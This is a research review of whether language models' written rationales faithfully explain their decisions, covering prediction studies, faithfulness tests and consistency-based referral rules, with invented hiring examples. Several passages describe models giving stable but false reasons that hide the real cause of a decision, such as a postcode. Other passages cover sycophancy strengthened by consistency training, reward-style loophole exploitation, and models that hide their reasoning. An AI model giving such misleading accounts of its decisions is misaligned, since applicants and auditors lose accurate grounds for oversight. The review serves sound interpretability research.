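In 2023, Chen and colleagues measured simulation precision, which leaves out the subtraction. On yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's rationales matched the models' actual answers about 80% of the time, which the researchers considered low. In one example, GPT-4's rationale was that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but it then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility, so convincing rationales were no better a guide to the models' other answers.

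### Eighteen models and seven datasets

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also measures accuracy without the explanation, and it is the best evidence in favor of rationales. It covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of its seven datasets consist of records about people. From a short description, the model had to predict whether someone had heart disease or diabetes, would have a recurrence of breast cancer, earned more than $50,000, would soon leave their job, or would open a term deposit at a bank. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. The test had four steps:

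1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related question. For the six sets of records, this is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age group and salary band.
3. Five observer models predict the first model's answer to the related question, without the explanation and then with it.
4. The first model answers the related question, which shows which predictions were right.

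The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. Choosing real records avoids implausible cases that artificial edits can create, such as an executive on a very low salary. Allowing two features to differ also helps with overdetermined decisions.

The explanations helped the observers predict all 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The table shows five of the models.

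| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and the explanation cut this to between 12% and 20%. The two most accurate observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started with less of this bias and gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A capable reader may therefore learn less from a rationale than the averages suggest.

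### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict the model, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was higher with the models' own explanations in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 (35.9% with its own explanations, 31.7% with the substitutes) and smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% and 33.2%).

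The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. However, the substitutes produced roughly 90% of the gain, so most of the useful information was available to an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. The remaining difference could also arise without introspection. A model that strongly associates low pay with resignations will probably use that association both when it predicts who will leave and when it explains the prediction, even if it cannot inspect its earlier computation.

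### Misleading explanations

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. About 6% to 15% of cases met this definition, depending on the model. The definition does not require that the observers would have predicted correctly without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway. It also leaves out explanations that misled only some observers.

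In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. The model answered each version only once, so the result may be partly due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

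Explanations were least useful for these dilemmas, with an average normalized gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Explanations made predictions about the dilemmas worse for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models.

The results on income are more encouraging for an auditor looking for discrimination. Highly misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. There were exceptions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status in its explanation, although its prediction changed when those features did.

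### Human observers and the choice of questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* shows how much the gain from rationales depends on the type of follow-up question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered general-knowledge questions and explained their answers. Observers then predicted the models' answers to seven types of follow-up question, three written by language models and four each built around a particular kind of change. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step rationales, its gain was 1.0 point on follow-ups that added background facts, because it already predicted 82% of those answers correctly without the rationales. Its gain was 23.4 points on follow-ups that replaced words such as "all" with "some".

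The scoring inflates the larger figure because it counts GPT-4.1 as wrong whenever it declined to guess. On the "all" and "some" questions, the rationales raised the share it attempted from 39% to 66%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 83.9% to 85.3%. If it had guessed at random on the rest, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 63% to 73%, a gain of 10 points instead of 23.

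The study also tested 28 volunteers, who had to choose yes or no every time. With GPT-4's rationales, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No comparison group saw the questions twice without a rationale, so some of that rise may have come from seeing them a second time. Even so, the result suggests that a rationale can make people much surer of their predictions with little improvement in accuracy. The model observers agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of predictions, so gains for model observers may not carry over to people.

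The type of rationale matters too. In a follow-up paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same researchers (Hong and Roth, 2026) had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Short rationales written after the answer improved these predictions by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved them by 18 to 24.

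Much of that reasoning was useful because it described the passage. In one case, it noted that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", so GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the office was founded. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18. For the Qwen 3 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, short explanations were more useful than the full reasoning, which was about five times as long.

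### Unusual behavior

The most important negative result comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They looked for unexpected behavior in models' responses to open-ended prompts, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30.

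Observers had to predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five observer models, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers trained the two Qwen models to explain themselves, the models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

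Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the negative result differs from the positive ones because the tasks differ. Routine screening of applications is closer to the structured records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. But people are most likely to want an explanation when a decision surprises them, and the negative result concerns surprising behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect each model's behavior, and neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. This does not directly contradict the small advantage for models' own explanations, because predicting an edit's effect after training is a different task from writing an explanation.

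### The dispute over faithfulness tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to rationales that models write themselves. Many tests change the input and compare the verdicts, assuming that similar decisions about similar inputs reflect similar reasoning. But a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma. If a researcher deletes the facts that a rationale cites, the model may fall back on general knowledge or refuse to answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to treating a single run as definitive.

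In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, each model produced only one answer and one explanation per question. That is too little to judge how much any individual explanation helps predict the model, but enough to estimate the average. Each explanation is a random sample from those the model might have written, so over thousands of questions the unusually helpful and unhelpful ones largely cancel out.

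Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well an observer can predict them. To measure this effect, the researchers sampled two models repeatedly. An observer who always knew the most common answer would have achieved a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. In a smaller check, three versions of the prompt gave normalized gains of 26% to 30%, so the wording made little difference.

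Even after averaging, a positive gain shows only that rationales contain useful information. A rationale can be useful without reporting what produced the verdict, as the explanations borrowed from other models show. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge rationales by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their approach still needs some test of faithfulness.

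### How an average can hide bad rationales

A positive average gain is compatible with many useless or harmful rationales. Suppose an observer uses each of the 50 rationales in the screening case to predict the same 100 related verdicts, and would get 70 right without any rationale. The results might be:

| Main reason | Runs | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing certificate | 22 | 90 | +20 points |
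| Short tenure | 15 | 65 | −5 points |
| Vague project descriptions | 9 | 70 | 0 points |
| Career gap | 4 | 60 | −10 points |

The rationales improve predictions by an average of 6.5 points over the 50 runs, well within the range that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports. But 28 of the 50 rationales do not help, and 19 of those make the predictions worse. An applicant who receives one rationale cannot tell whether it helps.

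None of these prediction studies measures the gain separately for repeated rationales of the same verdict. Hong and Roth used one rationale of each type per question. Chen and colleagues scored four explanations per question, but these came from two models and two output orders rather than from reruns.

The closest comparison comes from research on models' internal features. In an example from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model described one feature of the small model Pythia-160M five times, each time from a separate sample of the same collection of texts. All five descriptions concerned formal or technical material, and their average cosine similarity was 0.88. But their scores for predicting the feature's activity ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. So similar explanations may differ greatly in how well they predict a feature's activity, although noise in the scoring could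 also produce this spread.

Individual rationales can be scored. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models with a score based on how well an observer can use an explanation to predict the model's sampled behavior. In the screening case, a researcher could sample 50 rationales for the same rejection and have the same observer use each one to predict the model's verdicts on the same set of related applications. The researcher would then compare these predictions with the model's usual verdict on each application, found by running it several times. This would show whether the most common reason is also the most informative, which an employer would need to know before choosing a rationale by majority vote.

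## Why a consistent rationale can still be unfaithful

Suppose a screening model rejects everyone from certain postcodes and gives "insufficient experience" as the reason in all 50 runs. Adding five years of experience to an application doesn't change the decision, but changing the postcode gets the applicant advanced.

Another model rejects anyone who cannot work nights or has no driving license. An applicant reports both problems, and the model cites night work in 25 runs and the license in the other 25. A random pair of runs gives the same reason only 49% of the time, but every rationale names a fact that was enough by itself for a rejection.

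The table adds two more invented models to cover every combination.

| | Faithful rationales | Unfaithful rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Same reason in all 50 runs | Rejects anyone without a certificate and cites the missing certificate | Rejects by postcode and cites insufficient experience |
| Two reasons, 25 runs each | Rejects anyone who cannot work nights or has no license, and cites one of the two | Rejects by postcode and cites either insufficient experience or vague project descriptions |

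The two models in each row have identical consistency scores, so those scores cannot show which one is faithful. Consistency and faithfulness might still tend to occur together in practice, but only measurement can establish that.

Researchers have sometimes used stability as a substitute for faithfulness. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) examined methods that score how much each input word mattered, and treated the scores as faithful if they stayed similar after changes that should not affect how the model decides. A method that ignored the model and scored words only by their position would pass this test.

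Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, found a case of a stable but misleading account. They partly colored in line drawings and asked five models what color each object was. The models also had to state what share of an object's pixels must be red for it to count as red. GPT-5's stated threshold rose by only about 3 percentage points between uncolored and fully colored drawings. But the model followed this rule about 25 percentage points less often for objects in their usual colors, such as a red apple, than for abstract shapes with a similar amount of color. The object's usual color evidently influenced GPT-5's answers, but its stated rule did not include that influence.

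People in the same study did not follow their stated rules exactly either. Their average stated threshold was 60% or 52%, depending on when they were asked, but they began calling objects colored at about 33% or 26%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to people overestimating colored areas. The earlier research they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%, which would not explain the whole gap.

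### Where stable but false reasons come from

A model can learn conventional reasons from human text. Lack of experience is a common reason to reject an applicant, so a model can cite it without any information about what caused its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no such information, because they generate explanations by the same process as any other output. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the explanations can still be right if the model imitates people well enough in both its decisions and its explanations. They fail when a decision depends on something that people rarely give as a reason. In the nursing example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 never cited gender, but it cited the candidates' traits or skills in 85% of runs, and in 83% after the researchers swapped the genders.

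The prompt can also produce agreement. If an employer's form offers four possible reasons and omits postcode, no run can report the postcode. Examples in the prompt may more subtly steer every run toward the same reasons. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), researchers showed models 20 examples with human-written explanations before each question. They warn that such examples can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model.

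Training that rewards agreement can make rationales more consistent but less faithful, because it can make a common false reason nearly universal. Suppose a model rejects job applicants because of their postcode, but gives experience as the reason in 60% of runs and postcode in the other 40%. A developer samples five rationales at a time and trains the model to give the majority reason. If the training works perfectly, the false reason's share rises to 68% after one round, 81% after two and 95% after three.

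Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can strengthen a fault. They applied seven methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally made the models exploit task loopholes less, but more often than not made them more likely to confirm a user's wrong answer, a form of sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for consistency removes brittle faults and reinforces stable ones. They measured behavior, not rationales, so extending the result to rationales is an extrapolation.

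Finally, the rationales may all leave out the same influence. For example, nearly all the texts in the résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues left out the candidate's name. Consistency scores compare what the rationales contain, so they cannot detect an influence that all of them omit.

### Whether faithfulness tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency. They mean that a model's answers and explanations fit together when researchers change the prompt or the reasoning, not that its rationales agree from run to run. The model that always cites experience gives consistent rationales, but it is not self-consistent in this sense because adding experience does not change its verdict.

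Parcalabescu and Frank use the usual definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the reasoning behind a prediction (Jacovi and Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, 2020). Self-consistency tests compare only a model's outputs, not that reasoning. A model might produce its answers and explanations through different internal pathways and still keep them compatible. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

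They compare the tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may tell a false story consistently for hours. A test of the model's internals would be closer to a lie detector. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, similarly concludes that checking whether the steps of a model's reasoning fit together can filter out unfaithful reasoning but cannot verify the computation behind the reasoning that passes.

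Even if a model passes a consistency test, the next edit to the input might expose an inconsistency. If a model departs from its stated reasons in one application in 1,000, an auditor who tests 500 applications has only about a 39% chance of finding an example.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests and a new one on 11 open models to support their argument. On one language-inference dataset, 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed one test and 1% passed another. Part of this gap might be real, since the first test was for explanations written after the answer and the second was for reasoning written before it. But pass rates on the five tests of reasoning written beforehand still ranged from 1% to 58%. This is strong evidence that the tests are not interchangeable, though they could still be measuring different parts of faithfulness.

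Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. If φⱼ is the contribution of input token j to an output token, its relative contribution is:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

The method averages these values separately over the answer's tokens and the explanation's tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages.

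When seven models were each run three times, the older tests gave quite variable results because the explanations changed between runs. CC-SHAP scores barely changed because the input contributions were almost equal even when the explanations differed. Different rationales may therefore draw on the same parts of an application. However, the score depends on which words influenced an explanation, not on the explanation's content. If a postcode influenced both a rejection and the choice of "insufficient experience" as the reason, the score could be high even though the reason was false. Parcalabescu and Frank classify CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency.

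### The case for testing behavior

Siegel and colleagues reply to this critique in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They argue that if editing an input changes a model's output, the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They also say that looking inside a model does not guarantee a reliable test. One method that used internal signals to detect when a model's answer contradicted what it "knew" often picked up unrelated features instead.

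Madsen and colleagues defend behavioral tests because many models are available only through an interface that hides their internals. In their hiring example, Llama 2 rejects a biology graduate for a software job. When they ask for a small edit to the résumé that would reverse the decision, the model changes the degree to computer science. It answers "yes" to the edited résumé in a new conversation, so they count the explanation as faithful.

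*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats helping an observer predict the model as part of faithfulness. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise treat faithful self-description as agreement between a model's descriptions and its behavior. They point out that a developer can create this agreement by changing either the descriptions or the behavior. The postcode model could learn to cite the postcode or to decide by experience. They also warn that a model might satisfy a consistency measure with cautious, unhelpful answers that avoid contradiction. A rationale such as "other candidates were stronger" would be hard to contradict but would tell an applicant very little.

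For an employer or an auditor, the behavioral view is largely right. They need to know whether more experience or a different postcode would have changed the decision, not whether the model adds up years of employment or uses a shortcut that always gives the same total. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. Matching the internal steps matters more when a model might behave differently in untested conditions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether results from ordinary settings would carry over to models that hide their reasoning.

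Internal tests also have gaps. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores an explanation by the share of its concepts that are important to the model's internal processing. One version checks whether the concepts can be detected inside the model, and another estimates whether they affect the prediction. The postcode model might well represent an applicant's experience internally without using it to decide, so its false rationale could pass the first version. The second version should catch that error. But both versions score only the concepts that an explanation mentions, so neither penalizes the rationale for omitting the postcode.

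Even with full access to a model, researchers would still have to decide what a rationale claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of their examples are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If s is the model's probability for its verdict, and R is the set of facts that the rationale cites:

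Sufficiency = s(all facts) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness = s(all facts) − s(everything except R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the cited facts alone support the verdict, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the verdict depends on them. Suppose the applicant who cannot work nights and has no license is rejected with probability 0.95 if the application mentions either problem. A rationale that cites only night work then scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 on both measures. This is an excellent sufficiency score, but the comprehensiveness score is no better than an irrelevant fact would get.

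The rationale is faithful if it claims that the inability to work nights was enough for a rejection, but unfaithful if it claims that the applicant would otherwise have advanced. A true but partial rationale can fail a self-consistency test, which qualifies Parcalabescu and Frank's view that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, because a single counterexample is too easy to find. There is still no definitive measure, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes the existing ones as proxies.

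### What inconsistency does establish

Inconsistency among rationales can still prove that some of them are false. Suppose that in the original screening case the verdict came first and each of the 50 rationales claims that its reason was the only one. The largest group, which cites the certificate, has 22 rationales, so at most 22 can be true and at least 28 must be false. If the postcode had caused the rejection, all 50 would be false.

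The share of true rationales can therefore be no higher than the largest cluster's share, but it can be as low as zero. When all the rationales agree, the upper limit is 100%, but every rationale could still be false.

The limit doesn't apply if each reason is given only as one that counted against the applicant, because all four rationales could then be true. If each is given as the main reason, only one rationale can be true unless two or more reasons tie for the most influence, as they do when each is enough for a rejection. A researcher therefore has to check whether the rationales use "only", "mainly" or "partly" before treating different ones as contradictory.

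The limit also holds only if all the rationales describe the same cause, which they may not if the model reasons before deciding. The model might discuss the certificate in one run and reject the applicant because of it, then discuss tenure in another run and reject her because of that. Each rationale could then present a different factor as the only reason and be correct about its own run.

A researcher can partly separate these possibilities by saving the working notes and verdicts from ten runs and generating five rationales from each run's notes and verdict. If rationales for the same run give different reasons as the only reason, some of them must be false. If they agree within each run but differ between runs, the runs may have had different causes, or the rationales may just be repeating notes that had no effect on the verdict. If the causes did differ, an applicant could receive a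 true account of the run that rejected her, correct the problem, and be rejected for a different reason in the next run.

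## Disagreement among rationales as a warning

Editing the facts in every application would take more experiments than most employers could run. Several researchers have proposed a safeguard that requires less work, mainly repeated runs. The model handles the same case several times, and software measures how much its rationales disagree. If the disagreement is high, a person reviews the case, even if every run returned the same verdict.

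Disagreement among rationales might warn of a wrong verdict, an unfaithful rationale or a case on which people would disagree. A signal that predicts one of these may not predict the others. For example, Teofili and colleagues found that Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful when its answer was correct, with a gap of 0.47 on their faithfulness score. The gap was at most 0.05 for ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1, so a warning that identified those models' wrong answers would do little to identify their unfaithful explanations.

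### Why counting verdicts is not enough

The usual measure of a model's certainty is the share of runs that give the most common answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that this share only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct, with no correlation above 0.6. On half of the questions in GPQA, a hard science test, at least 80% of a small model's runs gave the same answer, and half of those majority answers were wrong.

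Farquhar and colleagues group answers by meaning and compute the entropy across the groups. This doesn't help when the only possible answers are "reject" and "advance", because each verdict is its own group and the entropy is zero whenever all the runs agree.

Some newer methods also look at the reasoning but still depend on a split vote. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose among the sampled answers, partly by how consistent the reasoning behind each one is. The model was more accurate than majority voting, but it has nothing to choose between when all the samples give the same answer. *DiscoUQ* (2026) scores how much the evidence on the two sides of a vote overlaps, and skips this step when the vote is unanimous.

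### Stated confidence and measured agreement

A model can also state how confident it is in its explanation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) tested this with older OpenAI models on mathematical and common-sense questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 94.46% and varied too little to show which explanations deserved trust.

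They therefore measured certainty from the model's behavior:

1. They asked each question in ten paraphrased forms, or sampled five explanations of the original question at temperature 1.
2. They compared each new explanation with the original one. For step-by-step reasoning, they used the chain-of-thought agreement score. For lists of important words, they checked whether the top three words had the same ranks.
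3. They averaged the results, so a high score meant that the explanations agreed.

A truncation test measured the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning. More certain explanations tended to be more faithful on four of the five datasets, and the word lists showed a similar trend on all five.

This is weak evidence that disagreement among rationales can warn of a problem in an individual case. The comparison used only one average per dataset, so the trend may only show that some kinds of question produce both more agreement and more faithful reasoning. Tanneru and colleagues also report that correct answers had more certain explanations, but only 4 of the 20 statistical tests in their appendix were significant at the 5% level, and all four were for InstructGPT on mathematical problems.

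Da and colleagues repeated the comparison between disagreement and faithfulness on five newer models, using groups of 20 questions. If disagreement is a sign of unfaithfulness, the correlation between disagreement and faithfulness should be negative. With the agreement score from 2023, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.08 across ten combinations of model and dataset, and in eight of them it was between −0.2 and 0.2.

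The sign of the correlation between disagreement and faithfulness also depended on the measure of disagreement. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematical problems, the correlation was −0.40 with the 2023 score, 0.09 with embeddings and 0.68 with another score based on entailment. By the last measure, explanations that disagreed more tended to be more faithful. Neither study shows that when rationales for a particular applicant disagree, they are likely to be unfaithful.

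### Averaging the verdicts that explanations lead to

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, aimed to predict whether an answer is correct. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several explanations for a question.
2. For each explanation eᵢ, the model judges whether it follows from the question. The probability it gives to "true" is the explanation's plausibility, wᵢ.
3. The model reads the question together with one explanation at a time, and the software records the probability of each answer.
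4. The software averages these probabilities, giving more weight to more plausible explanations.

With x for the application and v for the verdict, the confidence in a verdict is:

Confidence(v) = Σᵢ wᵢ p(v | x, eᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

In an invented example, a model writes three explanations for rejecting an applicant:

| Main reason | Plausibility | Chance of rejection after reading it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
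| Missing certificate | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Short tenure | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| Vague project descriptions | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| Total | 1.8 | | 1.440 |

The confidence is 1.440/1.8, or 80%. Rejection is the most likely verdict after each of the three explanations, so counting the most likely verdicts would give 100%. The method can therefore give a confidence below 100% even when the verdict is unanimous, but it does not measure whether the explanations agree. If each explanation had led to rejection with probability 0.99, the confidence would be 99% no matter how much the explanations differed.

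The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with five explanations per question. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over the datasets, the method raised AUROC from 0.801 to 0.859 for GPT-4 Turbo compared with answer counting, but only from 0.789 to 0.800 for GPT-3.5.

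The method did not improve calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are correct. The average calibration error rose from 0.150 to 0.189 for GPT-3.5 and hardly changed for GPT-4 Turbo. The scores can help to decide which cases to review first, but a score of 80% does not reliably mean an 80% chance of being right.

The plausibility weights also contributed little. For GPT-3.5, removing them lowered average AUROC by less than 0.01, while keeping them but only counting answers lowered it by more than 0.04. Most of the benefit came from recording how strongly each explanation supported an answer, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Explanations written before the answer worked better than those written after it on all five datasets.

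### Unanimous verdicts with divided rationales

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) test the proposal most directly in *Unanimously Wrong*. They had Qwen3-8B answer each medical exam question eight times. On one benchmark, MedQA, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, but 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong.

For each unanimous answer, they extracted the concluding claims from the eight rationales. A language-inference model estimated the probability that each claim in a pair entailed the other, and the lower of the two probabilities was the pair's score. The average score over all 28 pairs had an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on a second medical benchmark. Counting verdicts has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such questions, because every count is the same.

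Disagreement among rationales therefore provides only a little information about unanimous errors. The extraction rule may partly explain this. In the researchers' worked example, the extracted claim is only that option C is the most accurate description, which repeats the answer without giving a reason. Comparing the reasons themselves might work better.

A more active test worked somewhat better. The model wrote search queries for evidence against its own answer, then answered eight more times with the retrieved documents in the prompt. The majority answer changed for only 14.0% of the 100 wrong unanimous answers, and for 4.2% of the correct ones. Asking the model to reconsider without documents changed no majority answers, so the documents' content seems to have caused the changes.

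Wang and colleagues combined both signals into a referral rule for MedQA. It answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% if it had answered all of them. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, it would refer 447 to a clinician and catch about 84 of the 134 errors, whereas referring 447 at random would catch about 60. The researchers also guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 15% among the questions answered, but that limit is loose because answering every unanimous question would also have met it.

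Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, used another method to detect hidden uncertainty. The model solved each problem five times and then compared pairs of its own solutions in five rounds. If the resulting ranking changed a lot between rounds, the method assigned lower confidence. The researchers counted a problem as unreliable if any of the five answers was wrong. This definition favors measuring confidence by how much the answers agree, because when answers differ, at least one must be wrong.

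In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to predict which social media comments human annotators would disagree about. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano judged each comment from different viewpoints, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Software then sorted the comments by whether at least four of the five verdicts agreed and whether the justifications were similar.

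The table compares each method with a score based only on the answers or verdicts.

| Study | Model and task | What the score predicts | AUROC from verdicts alone | AUROC with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Soatto | GPT-4 Turbo, five datasets | Correct answer | 0.801 | 0.859 |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, mathematics | All five answers correct | 0.816 | 0.843 |
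| Wawer and Chudziak | GPT-5.4-Nano, hate speech | High human disagreement | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, unanimous medical answers | Correct answer | 0.5 | 0.587 |

Most of the gains are modest, and they don't extend to every task. On questions that mainly require looking up facts, adding the rankings lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for selecting reliable answers from 0.839 to 0.742. The model had almost no preference among its five solutions to such questions, so the rankings added noise.

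### A referral rule with numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An employer runs a screening model five times on each of 1,000 applications. The verdicts split on 100 applications, which go to a recruiter anyway. Of the 900 unanimous verdicts, 90 are wrong, meaning that an experienced recruiter would have decided differently.

Software then sorts the rationales by main reason and counts the largest group:

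| Runs that give the most common reason | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 300 | 22 |
| 4 of 5 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 170 | 20 |
| 2 or fewer | 140 | 28 |

These counts give an AUROC of 0.60, close to what Wang and colleagues found for rationales alone. The next table shows the results at three possible thresholds, assuming each review takes ten minutes and catches every error.

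| Refer if the most common reason appears in | Cases referred | Errors caught | Errors caught by random referral | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 runs | 168 (19%) | 28 (31%) | 17 | 60 minutes |
| At most 3 runs | 358 (40%) | 48 (53%) | 36 | 75 minutes |
| At most 4 runs | 578 (64%) | 68 (76%) | 58 | 85 minutes |

The strictest threshold catches 11 more errors than reviewing the same number of cases at random, but it still misses 62. If a run costs one cent, the four extra runs per application cost $40 in total. The 28 hours of review cost $840 at $30 an hour, so most of the expense is the recruiter's time. That could change with a model that writes long reasoning before each verdict.

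The employer can fill in such a table only by having people judge a sample of its own cases, including some that the rule would not refer. A threshold set on other data may not work. When Wang and colleagues pooled data from two medical benchmarks to set one threshold, no threshold met any of their error limits, because the error rates on the two benchmarks differed too much.

With only five runs, the warning is also unstable. Under the strictest threshold, the applicant in the original screening case would have about a 40% chance of referral each time the employer applied the rule. More runs would make the decision steadier. But a rule based on overall agreement would still miss the isolated outliers that Turner and colleagues found, because one unusual rationale hardly changes the count.

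### False alarms from overdetermined decisions

The applicant who cannot work nights and has no driving license would often cause a false alarm. If the model cites each reason half the time, five runs will split three to two in 62.5% of cases, and the middle threshold will trigger a referral even though the verdict is secure.

The moderation study suggests this problem is real. When at least four of the five verdicts agreed but the justifications differed, human disagreement averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of the four groups. When verdicts and justifications both agreed, it averaged 0.59, although that group had only 41 comments. If a moderator concerned with harm and one concerned with free speech both want to remove a comment, their different reasons make the verdict look more secure.

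This result may not hold for reruns of a single prompt, where nothing pushes the model toward different viewpoints. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five copies the same prompt, their four-way sorting no longer beat a simple measure of how much the justifications differed.

In mathematics, Chaudhury and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more often right when it rated several of its solutions about equally good (a correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark). This can happen when a problem has several valid solutions. A rule that treats any variety among solutions as a sign of doubt would send such problems for review.

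Contradictory reasons justify referral better than merely different ones, but they do not show that the verdict is wrong. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give an example in which three AI agents correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how the drug works. Referring this case would be a false alarm about the recommendation, though it would usefully alert a reviewer to the problem with the explanations.

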